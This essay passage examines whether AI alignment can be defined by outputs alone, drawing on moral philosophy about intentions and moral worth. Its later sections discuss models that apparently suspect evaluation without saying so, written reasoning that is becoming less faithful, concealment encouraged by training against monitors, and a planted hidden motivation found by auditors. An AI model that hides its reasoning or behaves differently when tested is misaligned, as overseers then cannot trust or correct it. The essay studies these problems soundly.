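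Other philosophers give intentions a larger role. Lillehammer imagines someone who, purely to humiliate you, truthfully tells your friends that the judges threw you out of a talent competition. He thinks calling this a deliberate humiliation is normally enough to explain why it is wrong. *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* (2012) argues that the cases Thomson, Kamm and Scanlon use contain confounding factors, and that intentions matter in cases without them. According to course notes from Pomona College, the Kant scholar Barbara Herman thinks intentions are usually essential to whether an act is right or wrong.

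The people in this dispute could agree about every non-ethical fact and still disagree about the seller, so making E* fully informed doesn't settle step 2. An E* who shared Herman's view would be more likely to reject the seller's advice than one who shared Thomson's, and the description "fully informed" doesn't determine which view E* holds.

### Credit for the right answer

The process matters much more if the question is how well an act reflects on the agent. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) separates an act's *moral desirability* (whether it is right and how good it is) from its *moral worth* (how much praise or blame the agent deserves for it). If two people give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant advised it, their gifts are equally desirable but they don't deserve equal praise.

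On Arpaly's account, an agent deserves praise for doing the right thing if she did it for the reasons that make it right. Markovits (2010) defends a similar condition in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is profitable, doesn't meet it. Arpaly argues that moral worth is different from reliability by imagining a world where an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions, and where the shopkeeper still gets no credit.

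An agent can also act for good reasons that they wouldn't cite. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery though he believes this is wrong because it amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person and acts on that perception, so he deserves praise even though he explicitly reasons that his act is wrong. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) describes a rival view on which an act has moral worth if and only if the agent does it because it is right, so Huck would get no credit.

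A person who calls a system aligned could have any of three questions in mind:

| Question | Planner | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| May it give Petra this advice? | yes | disputed |
| Does the advice reflect well on the system? | yes, if software can deserve credit | no |
| Will it give the next client good advice? | probably | only if Northgate's fund suits them |

The output-based definition judges a system by whether each of its outputs is acceptable. Although the definition is about a system, this test is closer to the question about permissibility than to an appraisal of an agent. It covers every context that counts, including the advice to the next client, but it leaves out credit. Someone choosing a financial adviser might not care about credit, any more than a customer of Kant's shopkeeper needs to admire him. But researchers who use "aligned" for what a system is optimizing for, as in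 Jha and colleagues' Takeover Avoidance, want to know about the system itself, and a fully informed evaluator who ignored the seller's aim would not answer their question.

### Wanting to be approved of

If being right just is being approved of by a certain observer, then somebody who wants to do what is right apparently wants to be approved of, which seems a rather shallow motive. The philosopher Nick Zangwill raised this objection in 2001 against all theories that explain morality by somebody's responses. Kawall (2004), in *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty*, sets it out as a dilemma:

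- If the theory refers to responses that an act *warrants*, then whatever warrants them explains why the act is right, and the responses do no work.
- If it refers only to responses that certain people would have, then anyone who understands the theory and tries to do right is seeking those people's approval. Zangwill thinks this leaves no room for the motive of duty, which is doing right for its own sake.

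Kawall largely accepts the first point and rejects the second. Billions of religious believers identify what is right with what God approves of, and it would be strange to call Martin Luther King's motives shallow for that reason. Kawall also compares two women who want saints to approve of what they do. Alicia wants their approval because she thinks being right consists in having it, and she would stop seeking it if she changed her mind. Zangwill's description fits only Brandi, who wants their approval because saints are popular and she wants them to like her.

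Zangwill might say that virtuous observers disapprove of torturing puppies because it is already wrong, in which case they only detect its wrongness. Kawall replies that the observers' benevolence is enough to explain their disapproval, since they care about suffering for its own sake and don't need to perceive a further moral fact. This answers the Euthyphro question consistently, but it requires an observer who is virtuous as well as informed.

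The reply is less useful to somebody who defines alignment by outputs. A system that aims at E*'s acceptance could resemble either Alicia or Brandi, and the two kinds of system might behave identically for as long as anyone watched. Kawall distinguishes Alicia from Brandi by asking why each wants approval and whether she would still want it if it had nothing to do with being right. He can do this because his theory is about which acts are right, so he can judge motives separately. An output-based definition gives no basis for judging the two systems differently if they would behave identically in every context that counts.

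### Three defences

A defender of the output-based definition can hide the process from E. E then sees only the advice and Petra's circumstances, so E must give the planner and the seller the same verdict. Actual evaluators often work like this, for good reasons. The pharmacists in Chase and colleagues' study didn't know which model had chosen each drug, so they couldn't favour a model they liked.

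Idealization was supposed to give the evaluator all the relevant facts, so hiding any of them defeats its purpose. If the process behind an output is irrelevant, a fully informed E* will ignore it and nobody needs to hide it. If it is relevant, an E who doesn't know about it is like the family doctor who has never heard of the drug interaction. Hiding information makes sense when evaluators would misuse it, but an idealized evaluator is not supposed to have that fault. The defender could say that E is "fully informed about everything except how the output came about", but would then have to justify the exception. Firth refused to put this kind of limit on his observer.

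It would be better to let E* know everything but change the question to "would this advice be acceptable whichever system had written it?" That keeps the definition output-based. But E* can then no longer object to the seller as such, even if E* thinks there is something to object to.

Alternatively, the defender can **count visible reasoning as output**. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. If the seller writes "recommend Northgate for the payment", its output differs from the planner's, and E can reject it. The defender then gives up the idea that only the final answer counts, which may be acceptable, since a doctor's notes are also part of the doctor's work. But this works only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. If the seller writes out the planner's reasoning and still chooses the fund for the payment, the difference between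 them is again a non-behavioral fact.

Finally, the defender can **use the process only as evidence about other outputs**. The seller will recommend Northgate's fund to clients it doesn't suit. Those recommendations are unacceptable outputs, which the definition already covers, so they make the seller misaligned. Scanlon makes the same point about people's intentions, which he says have "predictive significance".

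This defence explains most of what worries people about the seller, and why testing outputs isn't enough in practice. If Northgate's fund is the best choice for 99% of clients, a system that always recommends it has about a 37% chance of giving good advice to every one of 100 randomly chosen clients, while an evaluator who could see why it picked the fund would recognize the problem after one client.

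The defence has to count a system as aligned if its bad process never produces a bad output. Suppose a law required Northgate and other companies to pay only for clients whom their own funds suit best. The seller would then give everybody the same advice as the planner, like the shopkeeper in Arpaly's world with the invisible hand, and it would count as aligned. Some people will accept that, but the defence also can't explain why a *fully informed* E* would ever look at the process. E* already knows what the system would do in every context, so it doesn't need the process as evidence. If E* still rejects the seller, it must be for some reason other than the seller's outputs, and the definition is no longer output-based.

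### What evaluators look at now

Developers have graded models' reasoning as well as their answers for several years, at first in mathematics. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers to school maths problems as training on individual steps. But they also found that getting the reasoning right required feedback on the steps, or a learned imitation of that feedback. In 2023, OpenAI researchers found that, on harder problems, a checker trained on steps picked out correct solutions better than one trained on final answers. In these experiments, a step was right or wrong regardless of what the evaluator thought of it, which isn't true of much advice.

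*MoReBench* (2025) applies the idea to moral reasoning. It consists of 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat a meal that a friend has cooked badly but with care. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a language model judges which criteria a piece of reasoning meets. Only about 24% of the criteria concern whether the outcome is helpful or harmless. The rest concern things like noticing the relevant considerations and explaining how they bear on each other.

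The researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite answers to 30 of the dilemmas, to check that the criteria didn't favour one conclusion. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So this evaluator judges the reasoning largely independently of the verdict it supports, which is almost the reverse of an output-based definition. Großmann reports a related proposal called "cognitive alignment", under which a system should weigh considerations as the person it serves does, not just predict what that person would choose.

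Both approaches need access to the reasoning. *MoReBench* grades the text that models write before answering, but for commercial models it usually has only a generated summary of that text. Even the full text may make the actual reasoning look better or worse than it is. Huck's explicit deliberation would probably score badly, although on Arpaly's reading he acts for the right reasons. A system could also write excellent moral reasoning that had little to do with its answer.

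There is evidence that models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Großmann cites work from 2025 in which reading such text helped to detect misbehaviour, but training models against the monitors could encourage concealment. Developers who count visible reasoning as output and train systems until evaluators accept it may therefore make that reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

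Researchers have also tried to read the process more directly. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes translating them into text with two more copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, which rewards explanations that preserve the information in the activation.

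Anthropic used this method on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code. In 16% of cases, the explanations contained signs that the model suspected a test, though it never wrote this down. The figure was under 1% for conversations with real users. In another experiment, the researchers gave a small model a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. AI auditors without access to the training data responsible found the motivation 12–15% of the time with the translation tool and less than 3% of the time without it. The tool clearly helped, but the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

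The explanations can also be wrong. Anthropic found that they sometimes mention details that appear nowhere in the conversation. Researchers can catch those mistakes by rereading the conversation, but mistakes about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so they confirmed their main findings by other methods.

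Plausibility is a poor substitute for such checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Similarly, several older tools for explaining AI systems produce convincing explanations even for networks with random settings that have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to say how uncertain it is.

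In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to understand models completely to doing work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team changed partly because worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

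An actual evaluator who used a translation tool on Petra's adviser might read that it was "thinking about Northgate's payment". The evaluator would then have to work out whether the adviser was the seller or a planner whose reasoning the tool had mistranslated. One good way to find out would be to give the adviser a client better suited to another fund and see which fund it recommends.
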